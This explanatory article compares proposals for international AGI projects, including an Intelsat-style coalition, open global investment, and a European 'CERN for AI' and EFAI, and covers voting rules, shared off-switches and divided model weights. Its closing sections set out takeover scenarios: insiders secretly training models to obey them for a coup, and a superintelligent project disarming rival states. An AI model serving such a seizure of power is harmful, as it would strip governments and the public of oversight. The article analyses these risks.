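Military use also nearly drove away some partners. In early 1964 the Pentagon was discussing a deal to reserve about half of Comsat's planned system for the American government. European officials called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part. Armed forces eventually built separate networks for their secret traffic. Intelsat's members shared the inventions that came out of its contracts, but the treaty exempted rocket-launch technology, which had obvious uses in missiles. The military uses of an AGI would be much harder to separate,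 since a system that can plan a factory's deliveries can probably also plan an army's.

Intelsat's monopoly ended after the United States, its most powerful member, stopped supporting it. Most of the owners were national telephone monopolies, and Pelton says they often kept the savings from cheaper satellites instead of cutting their customers' bills. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competition would serve the national interest. New satellite companies then complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages because governments and foreign telephone companies backed it, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Decision-makers inside Intelsat also thought a private company could act faster. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and money to a private company, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). The Cold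 War was over by then, so the United States had also lost its main political reason for supporting the arrangement. In July 2025 a competitor, SES of Luxembourg, bought what remained of Intelsat.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan begins with nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Ideally, several of the other countries would form a group first and then negotiate with the United States together, as the Europeans did in 1964.

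Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to leave room for China to join later. It could buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it already uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get a discount in exchange for its factories' output.

The founders would set up a new organisation to develop AGI by hiring one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to carry out its very large training runs. The organisation would own the resulting models. A member with permission to exceed the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project would have to let inspectors check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research.

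| Shareholder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, free of charge | Apparently yes |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A non-member country would be in good standing if it didn't train large models without permission and didn't attack members. It would get some of the profits, paid access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke these terms would lose all trade in AI and its products. But Forethought's draft treaty lists the right to buy advanced chips (Nvidia's H100, from 2022, or better) only among the benefits of membership. A non-member in good standing could therefore use AI but couldn't equip a modern data centre of its own.

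Half of the free 10% would go to countries equally and half according to population. Suppose that 180 countries qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion. Each country would get about $280 million from the equal half. On an island with 100,000 people, that comes to about $2,800 per person. A country with 1.45 billion people, about 18% of the world's population, would get roughly $9.3 billion from both halves, or only about $6 per person. For large, poor countries, access to the models would matter much more than the dividend.

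Like Intelsat's first treaty, this one would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of building AGI, whichever came first. Five years was a reasonable wait for satellites, but if an intelligence explosion follows AGI, the country with a majority could by then be so powerful that the others would have nothing to bargain with.

MacAskill calls the details of the proposal "almost certainly off-base" and doesn't currently plan to develop it further. In a footnote to the forum version, Forethought adds that he has become more hesitant about any such project since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that automating AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people want.

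### Counting the votes

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. In the main text of the proposal, major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and when to release its weights.

The rule about founders would give the partners influence over those decisions. Even if all four of its intelligence partners agreed with it, the United States would be one founder short and would need one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those last four countries could block any major decision by voting together. But the eight partners could never pass one without the United States, because everyone else combined would have at most 48% of the votes.

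The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the rule about founders and requires only two thirds of the votes. How hard that is to reach depends on who has bought the 23%. Companies get no votes, so if they bought all of it, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is more than two thirds.

| Who owns the 23% | American share of votes | Extra points needed for two thirds |
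|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | None |
| Companies own all of it | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | None |
| Companies and countries own half each | 52 of 88.5, or 58.8% | 7 |
| Countries own all of it | 52 of 100, or 52% | 14.7 |

The top row may worry the partners most. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so nobody would own it at the start. Unless unsold shares counted towards the total, the United States could make every major decision alone until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. Under the draft, major decisions include amending the treaty, so the United States could change the agreement as soon as it was signed.

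The draft doesn't say whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they did, the United States would always need 14.7 percentage points from other countries. The eight other founders have 15, so all of them would have to agree, or the United States would have to find votes outside the group, possibly even from China. If China bought 15%, the two countries would have 67% of the votes and could make major decisions over the objections of every other founder.

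It is also unclear whether countries that got their shares for free would vote. Under the main text, countries get votes according to their equity, but only those with more than 1% of the investment get board seats. If the free 10% carried no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 67 votes, or nearly 78%.

Intelsat's first treaty avoided the problem by requiring the largest member's votes plus a fixed number from others, so the American share could never be enough on its own, however large it became. An AGI treaty could copy that wording or restore the rule about founders. Either change would take one sentence. A partner that signed the appendix as it stands would be relying on American goodwill.

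Even with the rule about founders, the partners could prevent new actions more easily than they could stop ones already under way. They could keep the project from deploying a model, but they would not have the votes to halt a training run that complied with the agreed safety policy if the United States wanted it to continue. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself, which is the kind of veto Baruch wanted to remove in 1946.

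### Off switches and divided weights

Votes would do little to restrain a country that had decided to ignore them, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would also share off switches, mainly to stop the United States from waiting until the project had built AGI and then seizing it.

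The proposal doesn't say whether one leader could shut everything down alone. If one could, New Zealand would have almost no influence over ordinary decisions but could halt the most expensive computing project in the world. MacAskill suspects that the United States "wouldn't stand for" shared switches. He offers an alternative from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

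Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a more flexible switch for a different kind of project. Each partner country would regularly send a message signed with its secret digital key, and the data centres would run only while enough messages kept arriving. With eight partners and a minimum of three messages, at least six partners would have to withhold their messages to stop the work. The partners could choose a different minimum.

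Any switch has to keep working even if the host country tries to remove it. An army that controlled the building could bring in engineers and give them as long as they needed to remove the switch, unless the chips themselves could not run without the messages. That would require special hardware, which someone would have to design and all the members would have to trust.

The project would protect the model weights in a similar way, by encrypting them and dividing the decryption key among the founders so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through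 a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

This would protect a stored copy well. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines then might be able to copy the weights. A useful AGI would be running almost all the time. Chips that keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor could help, though they would have to resist a government with unlimited access to the hardware. MacAskill includes the divided weights only "if technically feasible". The partners' best protection might be the half of the data centres on their own soil, which would still give them a great deal of computing power if the United States took the rest.

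### Would the United States join?

MacAskill argues that the plan would let the United States lock in its dominance by giving it most of the control over a monopoly. It would also share the costs, attract foreign researchers who might be uneasy about helping one country dominate the world, and give American companies priority for chips. Some American researchers might also prefer an international project to a purely national one, and be more willing to accept its strict security.

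The plan would cost American taxpayers less than a national project, but far more than the present arrangement, in which private investors pay for AI development. Because countries in good standing get a 10% stake for free, the holders of the other 90% would have to pay for everything. If a training run cost $1 trillion, the United States would pay about $578 billion and get 52% of the profits, while a national project would cost taxpayers the full trillion. In 1964 the government avoided paying by letting Comsat, which had raised $200 million by selling its own shares, hold the American stake. An AGI project could do the same, though MacAskill's note doesn't suggest it.

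The United States already gets many of the other benefits. American AI companies employ foreign researchers and are among the chip industry's best customers. These companies would probably resist the plan, since each would go from owning its models to competing for a contract. Bostrom thinks existing firms would find such work less attractive than running their own projects.

MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make. They could:

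- refuse to sell the United States chips or the machines for making them, or sell these to China instead
- forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects
- shut American AI products out of their markets
- build a rival system of their own, or buy up chips and allow only an international project to use them
- in the extreme, launch cyberattacks, bomb data centres or go to war.

The chip threat is the strongest, because the Dutch could withhold ASML's machines. But if they refused to sell, factories could still use the machines they already have, and American data centres could still use their existing chips. The refusal would hurt most over several years. MacAskill expects countries to become willing to make extreme threats when they believe AGI is close, but by then an embargo might come too late to stop it. The most important chipmaker is in Taiwan, which isn't a founder and depends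 on American military support. Japan, South Korea and Germany also depend on that support, so a threat to supply China's AI industry would endanger their own security.

A threat to close markets is more believable, since governments often restrict foreign products. It would work best if the whole European Union took part, because the EU sets trade policy for Germany and the Netherlands, the only two founders that belong to it. A ban on working for American projects would be hard to enforce against people who already live in California. Nobody would believe a threat from Canada or the Netherlands to bomb an American data centre. A nuclear-armed rival could make that threat more convincingly, but it would be very unlikely to do so to help another country get a seat on the board.

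MacAskill answers that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little, and he says the same was true of Intelsat. This is a fair point, but the Europeans had no threat to make in 1964, and the United States took partners because an international system served its own aims. It will probably join an AGI project for the same kind of reason or not at all. Fear of a rival's AI might be enough, or public alarm after an accident, or a president who wanted allies to share the blame for unpopular limits.

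The partners would have an easier decision if the only alternative were an American project without them, because a small share and a few blocking rights are better than nothing. But they would have to promise not to build frontier models themselves. Britain made a similar bargain over the atomic bomb, and the United States shut it out after the war.

### Buying shares in the companies instead

Bostrom proposes "open global investment", which would let foreigners share in AGI without a new international organisation. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. Companies could issue shares with extra votes and reserve them for citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible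 AI. A cap, perhaps 20%, would limit any one foreign country's stake.

The main attraction is speed. Much of the arrangement already exists, because anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Google's parent company or Nvidia. Governments would not have to negotiate a treaty, recruit a staff or raise a trillion dollars from taxpayers. Intelsat's interim treaty took two years, even though the United States was in a hurry and had nearly all the technology. The permanent treaty took almost another nine years to come into force. If AGI is only a year or two away, a plan that needs a treaty may never start, whereas companies could sell more shares to foreigners within months.

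Bostrom also thinks American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. In American courts, a later Act of Congress can override a treaty. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the army seized them in 1876–77 after gold was found there, and the Supreme Court didn't rule the seizure illegal until 1980. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreigners can sue under it. If rich and powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would also have a personal reason to defend shareholders' rights.

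That protection is weakest in a security crisis, when foreign shareholders would need it most. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign property during such crises. It can also cap foreign ownership of defence companies and restrict the votes and information that foreign investors get. An AGI company would matter at least as much to national security as a maker of fighter jets. China would have good reason to doubt that its shares would be worth anything in a conflict over Taiwan, and so to keep its own AI programme going.

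Share ownership would also spread the benefits unevenly. Bostrom estimates inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A national project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96, because they are only 4.2% of the world's people. Open investment is therefore slightly more equal than a purely American project by this measure. But Intelsat for AGI sets aside 10% for countries whose people own almost no shares, and under open investment those people would depend on taxes, aid or charity. The United States would also collect most of the tax on the company's profits, and Bostrom gives this as a reason other governments might prefer an Intelsat.

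Bostrom's proposal would not by itself slow AI development. It could include a single company with a government-backed monopoly or several companies competing as they do now, and he takes no position on which is better. If several companies competed, the race would continue, although foreign shareholders might be a little less desperate to win it for their own country. A monopoly would require the host government to suppress or merge the other companies, which would make the plan much less simple.

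Owning a share also doesn't give a foreign government much control. It can vote for directors, but the company's founders or early investors often have the deciding votes. It can't refuse a deployment, whereas four founders of Intelsat for AGI could under the main text of that plan. Regulation would come mostly from the host government, and Bostrom expects ordinary lawmaking to be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He suggests putting officials inside the company or having it meet regularly with a government task force. Either would again give the host far more influence than anyone else.

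Several readers of the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected to the incentives his plan would create. One, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, disliked the idea of rewarding people who, in that reader's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Another pointed out that investors who call for stricter regulation may lower the value of their own shares. Bostrom answered the complaint about rewards by suggesting higher taxes on enormous gains. The conflict of interest over regulation is harder to remove, because the plan relies on giving influential people a financial reason to protect the company. If testers found a danger that called for a six-month pause, many of those people would lose money by supporting the pause.

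Members of an Intelsat for AGI would also be investors, so they would feel some of the same pressure. But governments are also responsible for their citizens' safety, so they would have other concerns to weigh against that pressure. Bostrom says countries could start with shares and add a treaty once one became politically possible. Shareholders would then be among those lobbying over the treaty's terms, and they would have an obvious reason to oppose a rule that let governments halt a training run.

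## Can countries without a leading AI company build one together?

Middle powers are countries with money, talent or key suppliers but no leading AI company. Some researchers want them to build advanced AI together, without the United States or China, instead of joining an American-led coalition like Forethought's. Seven European governments began work on a small version of this in December 2026. They mainly want independence from foreign suppliers, a goal that sometimes conflicts with slowing AI development.

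### Independence and caution

In autumn 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Abecassis and colleagues. They think this leaves everyone else with a choice between dependency and weakness. If a country runs its hospitals, tax office and army on foreign AI, the supplier's government can threaten to cut off access or keep the best models for itself. If it refuses foreign AI, it falls behind countries that use it.

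Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad" (quoted in Reddel and Pataki, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*). *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control over AI among the dangers, but adds that even if the world avoids such disasters, most of the wealth and power from AI will by default go to countries outside Europe.

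A laboratory of their own could help these countries with both aims. They would have engineers who could judge an American company's safety claims, and they might find a worldwide slowdown easier to accept if it didn't leave them dependent on foreign suppliers.

The aims conflict over speed, because customers won't give up American models for much worse ones. On 30 November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Days later President Macron told a Paris conference that Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports. After saying that, he would find it awkward to announce a six-month pause for testing.

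They also conflict over treaties. A cap on training runs at today's level would favor whoever is already ahead, so the countries trying to catch up would have the most reason to object.

### A European "CERN for AI"

The most detailed European design comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes an institution that is meant to improve Europe's economy and security from its first day and could eventually work responsibly on the world's most advanced systems.

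CFG would set it up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. Such a body can take public and private money, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members. Hoos and Irgens insist on a treaty for their European research centre, but CFG thinks a treaty would take too long. CFG cites EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, which was operating ten months after the proposal to create it. But EuroHPC has been much slower to hire. It had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, partly because it had so few administrators and needed rare specialists, and hiring would be harder for a laboratory competing with Anthropic for researchers.

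Each member country would appoint a political representative to the board. A country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it had invested, major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the European Commission might get a tie-breaking seat. The board would appoint the director and approve any major model release or increase in model scale, with advice from a board of independent experts. A second expert board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission. Companies could advise but not vote. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists on the main board because they expect governments to interfere anyway and would rather have them do it openly.

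The research would have two security tiers. Universities and companies across Europe could join programmes in the lower tier, while sensitive work, such as research on AI for hacking, would stay with in-house teams, usually at a secure central site. This would also ease an old political problem, because many countries could host some research without splitting up the laboratory work that needs to be in one place.

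The laboratory would restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. At first, anyone could download them. Later, only approved companies would get the weights, and the laboratory would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them remotely.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Further costs would follow, since it estimates that AI chips will last only about four years.

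### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, want a wider partnership of middle powers. Their blueprint, published in November 2025 through Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, leaves more undecided than CFG's plan does, including the legal form, the voting rules and whether the partnership would release its models.

The paper compares four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI. It can buy access to American or Chinese models, use models that anyone can download, back a company of its own, or join a partnership. In the paper's table, only the partnership does well on all three of capability, independence and cost. But its capability rating assumes that pooled resources and clever choices would make the partnership competitive, which is what the paper needs to show.

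Abecassis and colleagues' best evidence is about training costs. A model has to be trained only once, however many people use it, so ten countries can save a great deal by training one together instead of one each. Extrapolating from past growth, they expect the leading training run to cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster of chips about $21 billion in 2028. They warn that these figures are unreliable, and note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026.

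The plan's chances depend heavily on which cost forecast is right. At the same growth rate, the leading training run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, which a group of rich countries could afford. Forethought expects the cost to reach about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, which a coalition without the United States almost certainly couldn't pay.

Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China, and Abecassis and colleagues also hope that a well-funded, responsible project could "call home" many of them. But the figure includes anyone who grew up in Toronto or Paris and has spent 20 years in California, so it doesn't measure how many would move.

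Members could contribute computing time, data or staff as well as money. Contributions in kind caused problems at ITER, the international fusion project, but computing time would probably cause fewer because, unlike reactor parts, hours on different modern chips are good substitutes for each other.

### Airbus: a late start that worked

*An Airbus for AI* (2025), by the Public AI Network, uses Airbus as its precedent instead of CERN. Abecassis and colleagues adapted their comparison from this paper. Airbus is the more encouraging example for countries that want a product of their own, because CERN publishes physics research, while Airbus is a business that started far behind American manufacturers and now sells more airliners than Boeing.

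American companies built most of the world's airliners in the 1960s, and no European manufacturer could easily afford to develop a large one alone. In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop the A300 together. Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but the British company Hawker Siddeley kept working on the wings. France and West Germany carried on, and their manufacturers set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970. A Spanish manufacturer joined the following year, and British Aerospace took a 20% share in 1979.

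The governments helped pay through launch aid, lending a manufacturer much of the cost of developing a new aircraft and recovering the loan through a levy on each one sold. Suppose a government lends €3 billion and charges €2 million per aircraft. Ignoring interest, it recovers the loan after 1,500 sales, which takes ten years at 150 a year. If too few aircraft sell, taxpayers lose whatever hasn't been repaid.

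Each country's industry also got part of the work. British factories made wings, French ones the cockpit section, German ones much of the fuselage and Spanish ones parts of the tail, and the pieces went to Toulouse for assembly. Dividing the work kept the governments interested but sometimes caused trouble. In 2006 wiring from Hamburg didn't fit the Airbus A380 airliner, partly because engineers in different countries had used different versions of the same design software. The problem contributed to a delay of about two years.

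Airbus took a long time to succeed. The A300 entered service in 1974, and then Airbus went more than a year without a new order. It won its first big American customer, Eastern Air Lines, by lending the airline four aircraft for six months, after which Eastern bought 23. Airbus reported its first operating profit around 1990, two decades after its founding, and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

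The United States complained for much of this time that launch aid was an unfair subsidy. In 1992 it agreed with the Europeans to limit direct government support to a third of an aircraft's development cost, but in 2004 it left that agreement and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. The EU brought its own case over American aid to Boeing, and the WTO eventually allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year and the EU to put them on $4 billion of American trade. The two sides suspended the tariffs in 2021, almost 17 years after the cases began.

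### What carries over when the product lasts months

Airlines wanted a second supplier so that Boeing couldn't dictate prices, and companies and governments that buy AI have similar reasons to want an alternative. Governments could also promise to buy from a joint laboratory, as Forethought proposes for other kinds of AI.

Airbus also didn't need to make everything itself. The A300 flew with engines from General Electric, an American company, and a European AI laboratory would likewise run on American chips. Relying on American suppliers is a bigger weakness for AI, because the American government already restricts exports of advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to these chips.

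Launch aid works much less well for a product with a short life. Airbus has sold versions of the A320 since the 1980s, but something better or cheaper may replace a frontier model in less than a year. To repay a €3 billion loan over nine months, the model would have to earn more than €330 million a month after running costs. Launch aid suits data centres better because the chips last about four years and a laboratory can rent out the ones it doesn't need.

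Catching up slowly would cost more in AI than in aircraft manufacturing. Airbus could survive a bad decade because the A300 was still a good aircraft afterward. An AI laboratory that spent ten years catching up would have to pay for a new generation of models every few months, at prices that have more than doubled every year. Dividing the work by country would also suit AI poorly, except for tasks such as preparing data or testing models, which separate teams can do in parallel.

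### What the seven governments launched

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the first of these ideas to get money from several governments and companies at once. Governments announced a European initiative on frontier AI in November 2025, but it did not launch until 2 December 2026. Its founders are the European Commission and seven EU countries, including France and Germany.

EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that publishes its research. Its first funding round is worth more than €1 billion, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private founders, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years, apparently as part of that sum. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year on their public supercomputers for five years. Legally, the laboratory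 will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a body that several EU members can set up with the Commission's approval. The Commission has promised to speed up the process, and Telecompaper expects the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

The founders say they want to go beyond large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and pursue research that takes too long for venture capitalists and too much computing power for universities. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the example of models of the physical world. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, whereas such a model might learn to predict what happens when a robot pushes a cup towards the edge of a table.

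This is a sensible choice for a laboratory that can't compete on size. Abecassis and colleagues recommend the same kind of bet because nobody knows whether making today's models larger will keep working. But it does little for Europe's independence in the next few years, because a model that predicts how physical objects move won't replace the American chatbot that a hospital uses in 2027.

Other European programmes are closer to that goal. In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to fund one project to train a European frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In July it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Only about €1 billion had been committed at the time, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’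 in a €30bn bid* (2026). The Oxford blueprint assumed there would be five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. That now looks very optimistic, since the deadline for bids was 12 November 2026.

### How large is it?

100 million hours is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. CFG's plan would pay for about 27 times as many. The think tank estimates that buying and connecting about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs €400 million, or €80,000 each, so its €25 billion for data centres would cover roughly 310,000 chips.

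If each of EFAI's chips did a thousand trillion operations a second, all of them together would take about 100 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law. That would use more than a quarter of the year's allowance and leave less for the small experiments that make up most research. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take nearly three years. Both runs would probably take longer in practice, because the supercomputers are in different countries and have other users.

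| | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion to start | About 11,400 chips running all year |
| CFG's "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion over three years | Roughly 310,000 chips at CFG's price |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €30 billion, mostly from private investors | Up to seven very large data centres |
| Anthropic | About $895 billion of future commitments | Most of the commitments are for computing and infrastructure |

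The last figure comes from a securities filing of November 2026, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It is several hundred times EFAI's initial funding. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic will spend the money over many years, much of it on serving customers rather than research. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which means it takes in about as much as EFAI's initial funding every week.

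The gigafactories don't close the gap either. American technology giants spend about 20 times as much as the whole €30 billion programme, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Schnitzer and colleagues want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026). Europe would have to triple its share while other countries are also building quickly.

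Governments could find more money, since €35 billion over three years is small compared with the EU's combined public spending, but they can't easily copy the way companies raise it. Anthropic's customers pay it more each time its models improve, and investors lend against that growth in revenue. A non-profit that gives away its results has to go back to finance ministers whenever it needs more money.

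### What a smaller laboratory could still do

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. A model that is a year out of date would be a poor choice for a programmer who can buy a better one, but it would be very useful if Washington cut off access to better models. It would also strengthen Europe's position in negotiations, because a threat to withdraw access is weaker when Europe has an alternative.

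However, countries can already download capable models for free. Abecassis and colleagues say in one passage that these models are three months behind the best closed models for some abilities, and in another that they are more than six months behind. On either figure, a joint laboratory that stayed a year behind would produce worse models than the free ones. They reply that licences can forbid military and some commercial uses, and that governments may stop companies from releasing models once these become dangerous enough. The second reply is stronger because, although downloaded models would keep working, a country that can't train replacements would eventually be stuck with outdated ones.

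Some safety research would also fit EFAI's budget. Researchers could study what happens inside models that anyone can download, or look for ways to make them more reliable. Thousands of chips are plenty for much of this work. Companies that sell to hospitals and banks would pay for reliability, and Abecassis and colleagues see an opening for Europe there. A public laboratory would also train people whom governments could later hire as inspectors, which would be useful even if the laboratory never produced a good model.

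A smaller laboratory might also find an approach that the leaders have missed. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that got fairly close to the frontier while spending less. But DeepSeek improved on a method that others had already shown to work, whereas EFAI is looking for something new. That search is unlikely to succeed, but it depends more on a few good people than on the size of the data centre.

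### Does another contender make the race worse?

Airbus's history gives some support to the fear that a new competitor would make AI development less safe. In December 2010 Airbus launched a more efficient version of the A320. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to update its old 737 instead, which was quicker. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US House of Representatives' transport committee found that pressure to compete with the new Airbus had contributed to Boeing's mistakes. Boeing and its regulator made those mistakes in an industry with strict safety rules, which frontier AI doesn't have. But flying became much safer over the decades in which Airbus grew, so competition and good regulation can coexist for a long time.

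EFAI is too small to frighten anyone in this way. In most race models, an extra team adds danger because it might win, and a laboratory with 11,400 chips has almost no chance of winning. A coalition that spent CFG's €35 billion and got within a few months of the leaders would add more danger, because it would give them a new reason to hurry and would have strong reason to hurry itself. Abecassis and colleagues hope that it would instead start a "race-to-the-top", in which companies behave more responsibly to keep their researchers from leaving for Europe. That could happen, but companies have so far competed for researchers mainly with money and computing power, and Europe has less of both.

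EFAI is more likely to speed up the race by publishing its research. If it discovered a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, American and Chinese companies could read the paper the same day and apply the method with far more chips than EFAI has. Europe would have paid for a discovery that widened its rivals' advantage, and advanced AI would arrive sooner. CFG's security tiers would reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive results inside the laboratory, but they would also make it less open, and openness is part of what EFAI offers researchers who could earn more elsewhere.

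The founders could still write rules for this, because the Commission has yet to approve the consortium. They could let the director withhold results that would mainly speed up the leaders. They could also commit the laboratory to any training limit that the United States and China accept and allow others to check. EFAI would give up very little by promising this while it is so far behind, and the promise would be much harder to get from a laboratory that had nearly caught up.

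## Who would control a joint project, and what could go wrong inside it?

The new European laboratory is so small that people outside Europe have little reason to care who runs it, but control would matter a great deal to them if a project merged the leading AI companies and banned frontier development elsewhere. The main objection to such a merger is that it would remove the rivals who could test the project's models, expose its mistakes or offer its customers an alternative. Public oversight would have to replace those checks, and most proposals cover oversight in much less detail than shares and votes.

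### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several competing projects with a single Western one that works closely with the American government. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulators could slow the companies down without merging them. A merger would also end any competition between them on safety.

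A joint project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might merge its own companies in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had promoted the merger to voters as the way to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause, even with a long lead.

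The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would be easier to guard but more tempting to attack. Concentration of power is the only consideration that clearly counts against merging. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, because it would have no rivals to lose customers to. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can direct one project much more easily than five. Forethought worries that a few people in charge could secretly train the models to obey them, then use the models to stage a coup. Hardly anyone outside the project would have the skill to find out, because there would be no rival developers.

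Governments could reduce the risks of a monopoly by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But the project itself wouldn't face the threat of bankruptcy that makes companies in a competitive market serve their customers. It would serve them only because a rule required it to, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the rule.

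Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, although it calls the question very unclear. That judgment depends partly on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a fifth but made a dictatorship three percentage points more likely, and the two outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the risk of losing control at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would lower that risk by only two points. Someone who put it at 30% should support the merger, because it would lower the risk by six. Forethought puts the risk of losing control below 10% and doubts that a merger would reduce it much.

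Forethought's later plan nevertheless favours an American-led coalition, partly because several governments could restrain each other. Private development concentrates power too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one expert imagined the three largest AI corporations selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, ranks a national project as the most prone to misuse, private companies next and an allied project least. However, Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions in an allied project and only consult the others. If so, the allies could restrain the American government mainly by threatening to leave, and the ranking looks too generous to the allied project.

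There are options between a single project and fully separate companies. A central project could do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then let several companies adapt and sell models slightly less capable than its best. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. This is a response to people who think training will become so expensive that a single project is inevitable.

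### How the first project could end up governing

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what it will obey. The obvious choice is a written constitution that the project's board interprets and can amend, which would give the board the final say over the AI's behaviour. If an intelligence explosion followed, the project might soon have superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. It could then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Other governments would keep their power only if the project let them.

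This depends on the explosion being fast, long and mostly confined to one project. If competitors caught up within months, or if new factories and experiments took years, other governments would have time to respond, and the project, though powerful, would still have to bargain with them.

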